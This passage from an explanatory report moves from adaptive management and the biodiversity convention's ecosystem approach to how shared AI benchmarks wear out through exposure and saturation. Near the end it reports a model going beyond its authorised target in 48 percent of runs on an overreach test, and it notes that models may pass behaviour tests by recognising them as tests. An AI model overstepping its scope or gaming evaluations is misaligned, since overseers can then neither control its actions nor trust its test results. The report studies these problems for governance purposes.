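Gambling on all four ponds gives the same average catch as the trial, but if the ponds sustain only 10, the manager loses all four instead of one.

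### When a trial is worth its cost

Walters insists that learning is valuable to a manager only if it might change a decision. The best action must be uncertain, and the choice must substantially affect the results. The manager must also be able to learn more from some actions than from others, and no hypothesis should already be very probable. The pond example was designed to meet these conditions, but real cases often don't meet them.

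The value of the trial depends heavily on whether the ponds are comparable. If the result can't be applied to the other three, the manager has to leave them at 10, and the average falls to 480. Walters found that neighbouring populations of a species tend to have similar maximum growth rates but very different natural sizes. The catch a pond can sustain depends on both, so a real manager should be slow to assume that four ponds share one limit. Comparable ponds also keep the manager from blaming the larger catch if a drought kills fish in all four, because the three ponds where the catch stayed the same will have lost fish too. Some managers have no second unit to compare. On the Colorado River, they can vary the water released from a single dam, Glen Canyon, so researchers compare the predictions of several river models with what happens after each release.

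Signals must arrive in time for the manager to act on them. If it took eight years to learn that the ponds could sustain 30, the total in the good case would fall from 1,080 to 720. Misleading signals would be worse than late ones. If an overfished pond looked healthy after two years and collapsed after five, the manager would already have raised the catch in the other three.

The possible loss from an experiment must also be limited. Walters describes two hypotheses that lead to the same recommended number of spawning fish, but one predicts an irreversible collapse if the number ever gets very low. A manager who tested this could destroy the fishery to answer a question that would not change the policy. Losses are easier to accept when the units being managed are small and numerous. Few people would object to an experiment on a few trout lakes in California's Sierra Nevada, because anglers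 have hundreds of others. An experiment on the only fishery that supports a town is much harder to justify to the people who live there.

Someone must also have the authority to change course. A manager who learned that the ponds could sustain 30 but had no permission to raise the catch in the other three would again average only 480. IIASA describes a project that diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor on the US east coast. The diversion did not help flush silt from the harbour, and it created a stagnant pool of salt water under the surface that trapped the silt. But the project generated electricity, so returning the river to its natural course was politically impractical.

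Trials are fairly easy in salmon hatcheries, since staff can release different batches of young fish and count the survivors. In a 1982 experiment that Walters praises, researchers varied the size of young coho salmon and the date of release. The best combination was smaller fish and later releases than most hatcheries used. Walters was surprised that nobody had run this experiment until more than 20 years after large investments in hatcheries began.

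### How many projects have done it

Walters has also been one of the harshest critics of how the method works in practice. In the 1997 article, Walters counted 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had joined over 20 years. Only seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Many of the rest vanished or never got past modelling. These cases are not a representative sample, but Walters helped invent the method and had good reason to want it to succeed.

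Ten years later, Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, estimated that there had been more than 100 attempts. Most had failed in that no experimental programme ever began, and the few that did begin had serious monitoring problems.

Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature more systematically. They found 1,336 relevant articles that mentioned adaptive management, 61 of which claimed to describe it in practice. These covered 54 separate projects, of which 27 had quantitative results and 13 compared their results with an explicit model of how the system worked. According to the review's table, four of the 13 clearly met all six criteria, which included at least two management options, regular monitoring and a change in practice in response to the results.

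The review counted 13 of 54 projects, or about a quarter, as genuine adaptive management. It is sometimes cited for a figure of under 5 percent, but that is the share of articles that claimed to carry out a project, and many of the others discussed theory or planning. Even a quarter could be too low, because the search missed projects that nobody had written up in a journal, and another 58 articles described projects that were still starting. None of the 13 was a fisheries project, although the method came largely from fisheries.

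Some projects did work through the whole cycle. US waterfowl management, which had run for 25 years, met all six criteria. So did the reintroduction of the hihi, a rare bird, to Mokoia Island in New Zealand, where managers tried four actions over eight years.

Walters blamed the rarity of such projects on a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a complicated programme. The 1997 article adds that researchers and officials sometimes protected their own programmes, and that agencies kept paying for more detailed models in the hope of avoiding experiments. Conservationists also disagreed among themselves, especially where an endangered species had prospered under the old management and would suffer if the ecosystem were restored. Scientists have little professional incentive to overcome these obstacles.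 Westgate and colleagues found that researchers cited articles on adaptive projects no more often than comparable articles on other subjects.

### The legal critique and the defence

US agencies adopted the term "adaptive management" widely. Fischman and Ruhl (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, studied how the method had fared when people sued the agencies that used it. They concluded that the method had lost something at each step from theory to policy to practice. They call the result "a/m-lite", a watered-down version that resembles ad hoc contingency planning. In this version, an agency approves a project, promises to monitor it, and says it will respond if problems appear. Ruhl (2011) notes that agencies often praise "learning while doing" in federal regulations but leave out the simulations and experiments of active adaptive management.

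Agencies can misuse adaptive management by promising to adapt instead of making a decision. An agency that hasn't worked out how to protect a species might approve a mine or dam anyway and say it will adjust later. Fischman and Ruhl warned agencies against using the method to avoid procedural duties, substantive standards and arguments with the public. But they thought the lighter version could be effective, and survive in court, if agencies designed and carried it out with more discipline.

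A later study, Fischman and Ruhl's *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, found that courts had overturned some of these plans and insisted on more rigorous analysis. In a memo on cases under the US law that requires agencies to assess environmental effects, EDF (2018) reports that courts have tended to uphold plans with specific monitoring protocols and thresholds for action. Without a threshold, an agency can monitor a decline for years without having to respond. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) urge AI policymakers to borrow from adaptive management. They found a similar gap in prominent AI frameworks, which allow for revision without saying what information would lead to it.

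Defenders of the method reply that the law is part of the problem. US administrative law favours final decisions that the public can see, comment on and challenge, while adaptive management requires officials to keep changing their decisions. *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl 2014) argues that the law should adapt to the method. *Nature or Nuture* (Houck 2010) describes the opposing positions in this debate. Ruhl thinks it unrealistic to expect a flawless initial plan for a complex ecosystem, and wants managers to have more flexibility. Bruce Pardy, another legal scholar, fears that without legal constraints adaptive management can become anything an official wants it to be.

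Both concerns are reasonable, and fixed thresholds partly address them, because officials can change the policy but have committed in advance to what will make them reconsider it. Some evidence suggests that formal commitments help. In *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems*, Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007) reviewed ten years of the Northwest Forest Plan, which covers 10 million hectares in the United States. They found that formalizing the adaptive steps and committing to monitoring had worked better than setting aside areas of forest for adaptive management.

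Another defence is that the alternatives may be no safer. Walters argued in 1997 that critics who call experiments too risky often wrongly assume that a sound conventional policy exists. Westgate and colleagues recommend that scientists explain the risks of not using adaptive management and work more closely with industries that extract resources.

Involving the people affected can also help, but it can't replace monitoring. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters was not surprised that a participatory approach to active testing had done very well, and contrasted it with California's marine protected areas. The law there required an adaptive approach, and many people helped choose the areas' size and location, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which areas, if any, were doing good.

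## Has the ecosystem approach worked?

Nobody knows how much the ecosystem approach has done for nature, because the parties adopted it without a way to measure its results. We have better evidence on whether governments applied it, and most did so only in part. Anyone who wants to borrow the approach for AI testing needs to keep these two questions separate, because a decline in forests and fisheries casts doubt on the twelve principles only if it happens in countries that followed them.

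### What governments reported in 2007

In 2004 the parties asked the treaty's Secretariat to assess how countries were applying the approach. The Secretariat reported its findings in an in-depth review, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Examen approfondi de la mise en oeuvre de l’approche par ecosystème* (2007). The review used 101 national reports, from just over half of the parties. The table shows how governments answered two of the questions.

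| Answer | Applying the principles and guidance | Developing practical applications |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, substantially or for most principles | 12% | 12% |
| Yes, in part | 74% | 59% |
| Under consideration | 10% | 23% |
| No | 4% | 6% |

Of these governments, 86 percent reported applying at least some of the principles, but only 71 percent had developed practical applications. Some may have counted a principle as applied before they changed anything in practice.

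Governments were also assessing themselves. In their reports, 83 percent said they had acted on a request to create good conditions for the approach, including suitable institutions, yet the Secretariat listed weak institutions among the main barriers. Only 8 percent had given other countries technical and financial help. Governments that sent no report may well have done less than those that did.

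### Why the Secretariat could not measure the effect

The Secretariat tried to assess whether the approach had helped slow biodiversity loss, but concluded that it couldn't make a precise estimate. The parties had set no targets or indicators for the approach. A ministry could, for example, report that it managed a forest within its limits without counting the trees or other organisms in it.

The questionnaire didn't separate governments that applied the approach at one site from those that applied it nationwide, or a programme for wetlands from a policy for the whole economy. A country that managed a single marsh well and a country that rewrote its farm subsidies to suit the principles could both truthfully answer "in part".

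It was also hard to know which projects to count. Many managers follow similar principles under other names, such as integrated river basin management. Reviewers who leave out their projects will understate how widely people use the ideas, but including them will credit the CBD with work that might have happened anyway.

The Secretariat did draw one global conclusion, that governments were not applying the approach satisfactorily. It based this on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large scientific study from 2005, which found that people were degrading or overusing 15 of the 24 ecosystem services it covered. That may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it, because services would also decline if governments applied the approach faithfully and it didn't work, or if it worked too slowly to undo decades of damage in five years.

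### The success stories

The Secretariat was more positive about individual projects and reported many successes, especially local ones. It concluded that the great majority of projects where managers had applied the approach effectively had balanced conservation with use and brought more lasting economic and social benefits. The word "effectively" weakens this claim, because reviewers may have judged projects effective partly by how they turned out, which would make the finding partly circular.

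Many of the examples came from an online sourcebook of 44 case studies in 32 countries. A companion paper, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *In-depth Review of the Application of the Ecosystem Approach* (2007), reports that 89 percent of the cases were compared with the approach's principles only after the work was finished. That leaves about five projects that tried to follow the approach from the start.

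Authors also decided for themselves which principles their projects had met. An author could, for example, claim the economic principle after addressing only one of its three clauses. Anyone could submit a case, and people have little reason to submit their failures. The sourcebook therefore shows that projects resembling the approach can go well, but not how often they do or whether the principles helped.

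Australia's Great Barrier Reef provides stronger evidence. In 2004 the authority that runs the marine park increased the area closed to fishing from under 5 percent of the park to about a third. Planners had divided the park into 70 bioregions, each with its own mix of habitats and species, and aimed to protect at least 20 percent of each. They received more than 31,000 public submissions, and the government compensated businesses that lost income. In 2008 the marine biologist Garry Russ and colleagues reported that within two years of the closures, coral trout, a main target of the reef's line fishery, had become significantly more numerous in the newly closed areas than in areas still open to fishing. This held across more than 1,000 kilometres of reef.

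The planners considered scale, the whole ecosystem, the people affected and money, much as the principles recommend. But they began in the late 1990s, before COP 5, so their work can't be credited to Decision V/6, and the closures had the force of law. Coral trout are also only one part of the reef. Since 2016, marine heatwaves, which no park authority can control, have repeatedly bleached corals in both closed and open areas.

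### What got in the way

The Secretariat found no new barriers in 2007. It grouped the ones that earlier reviews had identified under seven headings:

- People with a stake took too little effective part in planning and management.
- Few people understood what the approach was for.
- Managers lacked the capacity for decentralised, integrated management.
- Institutions cooperated poorly and had too little capacity.
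- Too few organisations could support the work.
- Perverse incentives, which reward people for damaging nature, had an overriding influence.
- Political priorities conflicted.

Some of these problems are practical. In the companion paper, the Secretariat noted that people may have no fuel to reach a meeting, nowhere to stay, or no documents in a language they can read. Money and patience can fix much of that, but problems of power are harder to deal with. According to the case studies, in many places the government was unwilling to hand over authority, and changes to institutions were slow and open to corruption.

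Perverse incentives are harder still, because some people profit from them. The Secretariat observed that incentives to overexploit a resource are often very strong. The ecosystem approach can help managers identify better incentives, but usually only if people also have stronger rights to use and control the resource. A herder who rests a pasture gains little if anyone else can bring cattle onto it.

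The Secretariat proposed describing the approach more simply and marketing it as a source of economic benefits. These changes could persuade some managers, since the Secretariat had found that local people often took up the approach for social or economic reasons. They would do less to persuade people who already understand the approach and would lose money by following it, such as a farmer whose government pays for new grain fields on drained marshes.

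To address the lack of measurement, it also proposed developing standards, methods for judging how far a project applied each principle, and indicators of results. Certification schemes in other fields already did something similar. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Application of the ecosystem approach*, the treaty's scientific advisers thought the approach "remains a useful normative framework", meaning a statement of how people ought to manage nature, but that it needed to be turned into methods for particular users. The parties noted these views at COP 9 in 2008, in a decision that the Convention published that October.

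### What scholars have criticised

People can't apply an approach consistently if they disagree about what it is. In 2014 Waylen and colleagues reviewed how writers had used the term "ecosystem approach" since 1957 and found three main meanings. Some writers used it as another name for ecosystem management, some for the CBD's integrated and equitable approach, and others for any effort to understand and value ecosystem services.

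The wording matters in practice because an agency that puts a price on a wetland's flood protection can call its work an ecosystem approach without involving local people or using their knowledge. Waylen and colleagues feared that managers would forget the twelve principles. They wanted more attempts to apply the principles, and comparisons of the results, before anyone abandoned them, and did not conclude that the principles had failed.

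*Environmental valuation and knowledge production in Swedish marine and water management* raises a similar concern that officials who relied only on research that treats the sea as a resource could satisfy the economic principle while neglecting nature's intrinsic value.

Legally, governments can't easily tell what they have agreed to do. Morgera and Tsioumani's complaint about muddled COP decisions applies strongly to Decision V/6, which asks governments to act "as appropriate" and give each principle "appropriate weight". A citizen who wanted to show that a government had neglected the approach when it drained a marsh could not cite a maximum loss, deadline or required procedure, because the decision contains none.

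### The approach in the Kunming-Montreal framework

In December 2022, 196 parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the treaty's current plan, with 23 targets for 2030. The ecosystem approach remains in the plan but is not prominent. Governments are to base their work on it, according to one sentence in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Section C. Considerations for the implementation of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*. It also appears in Target 5 of the Convention's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022), which covers harvesting and trading wild species.

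None of the 23 targets measures how well governments apply the twelve principles. The closest is Target 18, which addresses the first clause of the economic principle. It commits the parties to reducing incentives harmful to biological diversity by at least $500 billion a year by 2030.

The framework fills part of the gap the Secretariat found in 2007. Its monitoring system includes indicators for ecosystems, such as how much natural forest or wetland a country has left, but fewer than a third of the parties reported on the extent of their natural ecosystems in the latest round of national reports. Even complete figures would show only whether ecosystems were growing or shrinking, not whether the ecosystem approach was the reason.

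At COP 17, in October 2026, the parties had their first chance to review their collective progress. They had a global report based on national reports from 129 parties, or 66 percent of the total, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global report*. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) quotes the parties' conclusion that they would not meet the targets unless they "rapidly accelerated" action. Developed countries had already missed a goal of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025.

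The parties responded with a list of priorities called the Yerevan Pathway. In its summary of the meeting, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity included harmful subsidies among these priorities, but the final wording is weaker than that suggests. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis from a German foundation close to the Green party, negotiators deleted the proposed text on harmful incentives. They instead encouraged governments to speed up work on Target 18 according to their national circumstances, priorities and abilities, so the text refers to harmful incentives only by target number. Negotiators also cut a similar paragraph from a decision on bringing biodiversity into the policies of other sectors.

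In a closing statement, Astrid Schomaker, the treaty's Executive Secretary, was blunter than the negotiators, referring to "the persistent scourge of subsidies harming biodiversity" (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The parties had agreed to reduce such market distortions 26 years earlier.

### What companies have paid into the Cali Fund

The Cali Fund is a more direct test of whether companies will pay voluntarily. It belongs to the treaty's work on genetic resources rather than to the ecosystem approach, but both are based on the idea that those who gain from nature should support the people who look after it.

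The fund concerns digital sequence information, which is genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. Anyone can download much of it from public databases, so a company can develop a medicine from a plant's genetic data without visiting the country where the plant grows. The parties set up the fund at COP 16 in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the arrangement had non-binding elements and only indicative payment rates.

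Those rates are 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue for companies in industries such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant breeding. A company with $200 million in revenue would pay $200,000 a year. The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year.

By 20 October 2026, about 20 months after it opened, the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix (UK) had paid $5,000, E-BIOM (Belgium) $1,085, and TierraViva AI (UK) $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571. At 0.1 percent of revenue, $7,085 would represent about $7 million in sales across all the industries concerned.

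In the AFP article carried by The Straits Times, Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI explained the main difficulty, which is that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das, of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, knew of no country that had passed, or was even discussing, a law to encourage payments.

Companies also wanted safeguards on how the money would be spent, and assurance that national authorities would accept the fund's certificates, so that they would not have to pay twice. The international drug industry federation argued that the scheme overlapped with existing law and relied on wrong assumptions about how researchers use the data. Some of these objections may be excuses, but even a company willing to pay could reasonably worry about paying twice.

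The president of COP 17 proposed keeping the same rates. The draft text, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would also create a working group to develop the scheme and issue yearly certificates to encourage payment. It would allow early grants only once the fund reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected.

Landry cautioned that the small sum does not by itself show whether the fund has failed, since governments could still create better conditions for it. The sum does show that a voluntary request has raised almost nothing from companies whose rivals can ignore it, but not whether those companies would accept the charge if everyone had to pay.

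### Bad advice or unused advice?

The advice to reduce harmful subsidies is the clearest example of guidance that governments did not follow. It was part of the economic principle in 2000, the Secretariat listed perverse incentives as a barrier in 2007, and the parties were still arguing over them in 2026. This history doesn't suggest that the advice was wrong, and van Kooten's model of Canadian farmland supports it.

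The missing indicators and vague wording, by contrast, are faults in the text the parties adopted. Because of them, a government can ignore half of the principles and still report that it applies the approach, and nobody can prove otherwise. The text is also partly to blame for some of the confusion about what the approach is for, since managers in many countries misunderstand it.

It is harder to say who is at fault when a government understands the principles but ignores them because a powerful group would lose money. The principles are advice and can't force anyone to act, which would be a fair defense if the parties had only wanted to help willing managers do better. But they made the approach their main framework for action under the treaty, so it should include some way to deal with unwilling governments. By that standard it has fallen short, even if its advice on managing ecosystems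 is good.

It is still largely untested whether the principles work when people do follow them. A fair test would take similar sites, apply all twelve principles at some and ordinary management at the rest, and measure the same things at each for long enough to see a difference. Only about five projects in the sourcebook had set out to follow the approach, too few for such a test even if their managers had all measured the same things.

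## Which parts of AI evaluation are shared, and do they wear out?

The CBD's parties wrote the ecosystem approach for resources that careless use can damage. Much of what AI testing depends on doesn't wear out this way. Test items are the part most like a fishery, because they lose value as developers and their models are exposed to them.

### Sorting the components

It helps to sort the parts of AI evaluation by whether the people who hold them can keep others from using them, and whether each use leaves less for everyone else. It is hard to exclude anyone from a public good or a common-pool resource, but only the common-pool resource shrinks with use. Owners can exclude people from private goods, which shrink with use, and from club goods, which don't. A subscription television channel is a club good because its owner can shut out people who don't pay, and one more viewer doesn't leave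 less for the others.

| Component | Can its holder exclude users? | Does one use leave less for others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing software | No | No | Public good |
| Published incident reports | No | No | Public good |
| Unpublished incident reports | Yes | No | Club good, held by the company |
| Published test items | No | Yes, through exposure | Common-pool resource |
| Secret test items | Yes, until a developer sees them | Yes, through exposure | Privately held, but close to a common-pool resource among the developers who take the test |
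| Evaluator staff | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Access to a closed model | Yes | Only slightly | Club good, held by the developer |

Once testing software is published, anyone can copy it, and every copy works equally well, but somebody still has to fix and update it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats this as a reason to govern software and benchmarks as commons, since copies are unlimited but maintenance labour is not. That is a fair point about who should pay for maintenance. However, limiting the number of users would not help, because open software deteriorates from lack of maintenance, not from use.

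Incident reports describe harm or near misses involving AI models. Once a report is published, any number of evaluators can read it and build a test from it. Until then, the company that holds the report decides who sees it.

Computing power and evaluators' time are scarce, but their suppliers can sell or withhold them. Garrido-Merchán calls computing power the most clearly rival layer of AI, and access to it is easy to meter and deny. Testing can use a lot of it. One full run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings.

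Access to a model depends on how its developer releases it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can test it. If the model is closed, the developer decides who may test it and how deeply. Testing a model doesn't wear it out for the next evaluator, although it uses computing power and some of the developer's staff time.

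Test items are harder to classify. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang call a well-designed public benchmark a public good, because one group's use doesn't prevent another's. This is true of the file, but not of what people can learn from the scores. If a developer trains a model on the questions, a high score no longer shows that the model has the skill, and nobody can fairly compare that model with others. Esposito and Zhang include this loss in their equations, so published test items better fit the definition of a common-pool resource.

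The owner of a secret test can refuse to run it on a particular model. But to test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, therefore maintains two secret sets of 55 puzzle games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It uses one set to test models through developers' interfaces, accepting a small risk of leaks, and guards the other much more closely for its own competition.

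Of these components, only test items can lose value through several developers' combined use, so the principle about staying within limits applies most directly to test items. Staff, computing power and closed models raise questions of price and permission instead, while open software and published reports mainly need funding.

### How a test loses its value

Esposito and Zhang start with a single test item. Its discriminating power, or how well it separates the strongest models, is

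φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of frontier models, and z is the item's exposure. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability. A question that every strong model answers correctly doesn't help to rank them, and neither does one that they all get wrong. Exposure runs from 0, for an item that is completely unfamiliar, to 1, for one that is completely predictable. An item with an exposure of 0.4 keeps 60 percent of the discriminating power it would otherwise have.

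A test's validity is the weighted sum of its items' discriminating power. Esposito and Zhang treat a score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias, and a random error divided by the test's validity, so halving the validity doubles the typical random error. Adding good items reduces the random error but not the bias, which can arise when developers train their models for a particular test. A large test could therefore give a precise but wrong ranking.

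A hypothetical test illustrates how much each cause can reduce validity. The test has 100 equally weighted items, half at difficulty 1 and half at difficulty 2. Let φ(x) = exp(−x²/2), a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1. When frontier capability is 2, each harder item contributes 1 and each easier item contributes exp(−½), or about 0.6065. Validity is therefore 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.6065, or about 80.3.

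Suppose capability rises to 3. The harder items are now one step below the frontier and contribute 0.6065 each, while the easier items are two steps below and contribute 0.1353 each. Validity falls to 37.1, although nobody has leaked or misused anything.

Five developers then use the test, and each removes a tenth of the remaining unexposed value. This leaves 59 percent of it (0.9⁵), and validity falls to 21.9.

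| Situation | From difficulty-1 items | From difficulty-2 items | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 2, no exposure | 30.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Capability 3, no exposure | 6.8 | 30.3 | 37.1 |
| Capability 3, after use by five developers | 4.0 | 17.9 | 21.9 |

Only the fall in validity from 37.1 to 21.9 comes from shared use. The larger fall, from 80.3 to 37.1, comes from the rise in capability and would happen even if only one developer used the test, so an agreement to use the test sparingly could not prevent it. To bring validity back to 80.3, the test's owner would need about 43 new items at difficulty 3 to offset the rise in capability, and about 15 more to offset the exposure.

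Exposure does more damage when a test is new. If the five developers had used this test while capability was still 2, they would have reduced its validity by 32.9 points instead of 15.2. Evaluators therefore have the most reason to protect a test just after they write it, when developers also most want to use it.

The example assumes that exposure is the same for everyone. In practice, a developer might save the questions from a secret test and train on them without telling anyone. Its competitors' scores would still be sound, but they could no longer be fairly compared with its own model's score. If the questions reached the open web, they could end up in every developer's training data. The further the questions spread, the more of the loss is shared.

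### Why private producers spend too little

Replacing worn-out items becomes more expensive as models improve, because new items must be about as hard as the best models can manage. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster than the difficulty, since fewer people can write harder items.

The supporting evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work. On average, they earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

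The data come from micro1, a company that recruits such professionals and supplies them to AI projects. The company's page on the paper lists Esposito as its chief economist. Its founder and chief executive is the first author of *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper behind the "evaluative 1%" label. The company benefits if AI developers believe that expert judgement is scarce and worth paying for. The figures may still be right, but they describe a single platform, and most of its tasks may have little to do with writing benchmark questions. The data are consistent with the assumption about costs but don't establish it.

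The argument that producers spend too little doesn't depend on the pay data. Suppose a new item costs $5,000 to write and check, and is worth $20,000 in total to the developers, customers and regulators who rely on the test. A producer that can capture only a fifth of that value, or $4,000, won't write the item, even though everyone together would be $15,000 better off. In general, a producer stops investing when its own share of the benefit from one more item falls below the cost, although society would gain from more items until the total benefit of another one fell below its cost.

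Esposito and Zhang don't estimate the share that producers capture, so their model predicts underinvestment but not its size. Some companies do spend heavily on testing for their own use, such as having people review an AI system's output after deployment. But the results rarely apply to another company's product, so several companies may pay to solve much the same problem.

### How quickly tests wear out

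Many widely used benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest level reached so far and too close together to tell apart. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the uncertainty in their scores on 60 language benchmarks, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

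The exact count depends on how they measured uncertainty. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes close scores harder to distinguish. When they changed the settings, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but more than half moved to a different saturation category, usually a neighbouring one.

Age seems to matter, but the evidence is weak. Saturation affected 54.5 percent of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats the trend as only suggestive. Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in larger tests. This partly results from how their index is calculated, because larger tests have less uncertainty, but it is also a practical reason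 to write more items.

ARC-AGI-3 went from too hard to almost too easy within a year. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, but four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, so the games were too hard to rank frontier models well.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent, which it reached on the adapted setup.

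The gap of about 37 points between GPT-6 Astra's two September scores shows that a score depends on more than the model and the questions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) described a similar effect with an earlier model. Developers who share a test therefore need to agree on how to run it as well as what it contains.

Nobody has separated the effect of exposure on these scores from genuine progress. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of exposure in its two earlier benchmarks, even though it kept the official test items secret. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's own number-to-colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Exposure can grow without anyone leaking a question. The foundation's explanation is that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the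 answers automatically, and train on the results. It believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the secret games different in kind from the 25 public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less. This makes the secret games harder to replace, because designers need new ideas as well as new examples. The foundation set up its own game studio and had ten members of the public try each game. It paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

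According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter, and this benchmark does. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, which leaves little room to rank the leaders, but Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 0.42 percent.

Test makers can also renew a test by removing flawed questions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI did this after releasing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. This makes scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't add harder questions or reverse exposure to the ones that remain. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set, and scores have since risen well above that.

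### What test makers should publish

Esposito and Zhang distinguish item-level transparency from procedural transparency. Item-level transparency means showing people the questions, which increases exposure and makes a test lose validity faster. Procedural transparency means publishing who governs the test, who writes the items, how the organisation checks for contamination, and when it retires old items. This makes the organisation more accountable without revealing the questions. They recommend keeping live items secret, publishing the procedures, and making the organisation independent of the companies it evaluates.

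The distinction between publishing items and publishing procedures is useful, but their opposite effects on validity follow from assumptions rather than data. They assume that publishing items increases exposure and that publishing procedures improves the renewal of tests. Their equations also leave out an important benefit of publishing items, which is that outsiders can find mistakes they couldn't find without seeing the items. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, contained tasks whose automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

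Secrecy may also protect a test less than its makers expect. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The ARC Prize Foundation's experience suggests that secrecy might not be enough because developers can train on similar questions without seeing the real ones.

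A reasonable compromise is to let a few independent reviewers inspect test items still in use, under confidentiality, and to publish items once they are retired. Even retired items can reveal a test's style, so their replacements need to differ in more than wording. The success of this arrangement depends partly on how many people are able to review difficult items and don't work for the developers being tested.

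### What carries over to safety tests

ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam measure capability, and people use them largely to rank models. Tests of dangerous capabilities are similar in design, but evaluators often use them to check whether a model has reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*. Evaluators can no longer use ExploitBench to measure how much more capable the next model is, but they can still use it to check whether a model needs stronger safeguards, provided the test was difficult enough to show that.

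The formula is less suitable for tests of behaviour. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will stay within its instructions doesn't need the leading models to get different scores. Ideally, they would all pass. The test would then be useless for ranking them, but the result would be good news if it was valid.

Exposure is at least as serious a problem for behaviour tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference may reflect better judgement, but a model could also get a perfect score because it had learned to handle that kind of test or because it recognised that it was being tested. The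 score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Developers have good reason to train models on known failures, since the purpose of finding a failure is to fix it. But once a developer has trained a model on a set of scenarios, evaluators need unfamiliar ones to find out whether the model behaves well elsewhere. If several developers train on the same published scenarios, evaluators lose a test for all of those developers' models at once.

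## How is safety testing shared today, and who controls it?

Competing developers already share some of their safety testing. In every arrangement, one or more parties have the power to choose the questions, run the models and decide what the public may read. Usually, at least one party can also withdraw if the results are unwelcome. Developers hold most of these powers over tests of their own models. When governments test together, the institutes that run the testing platform hold much of the control.

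### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that they would not interrupt the tests.

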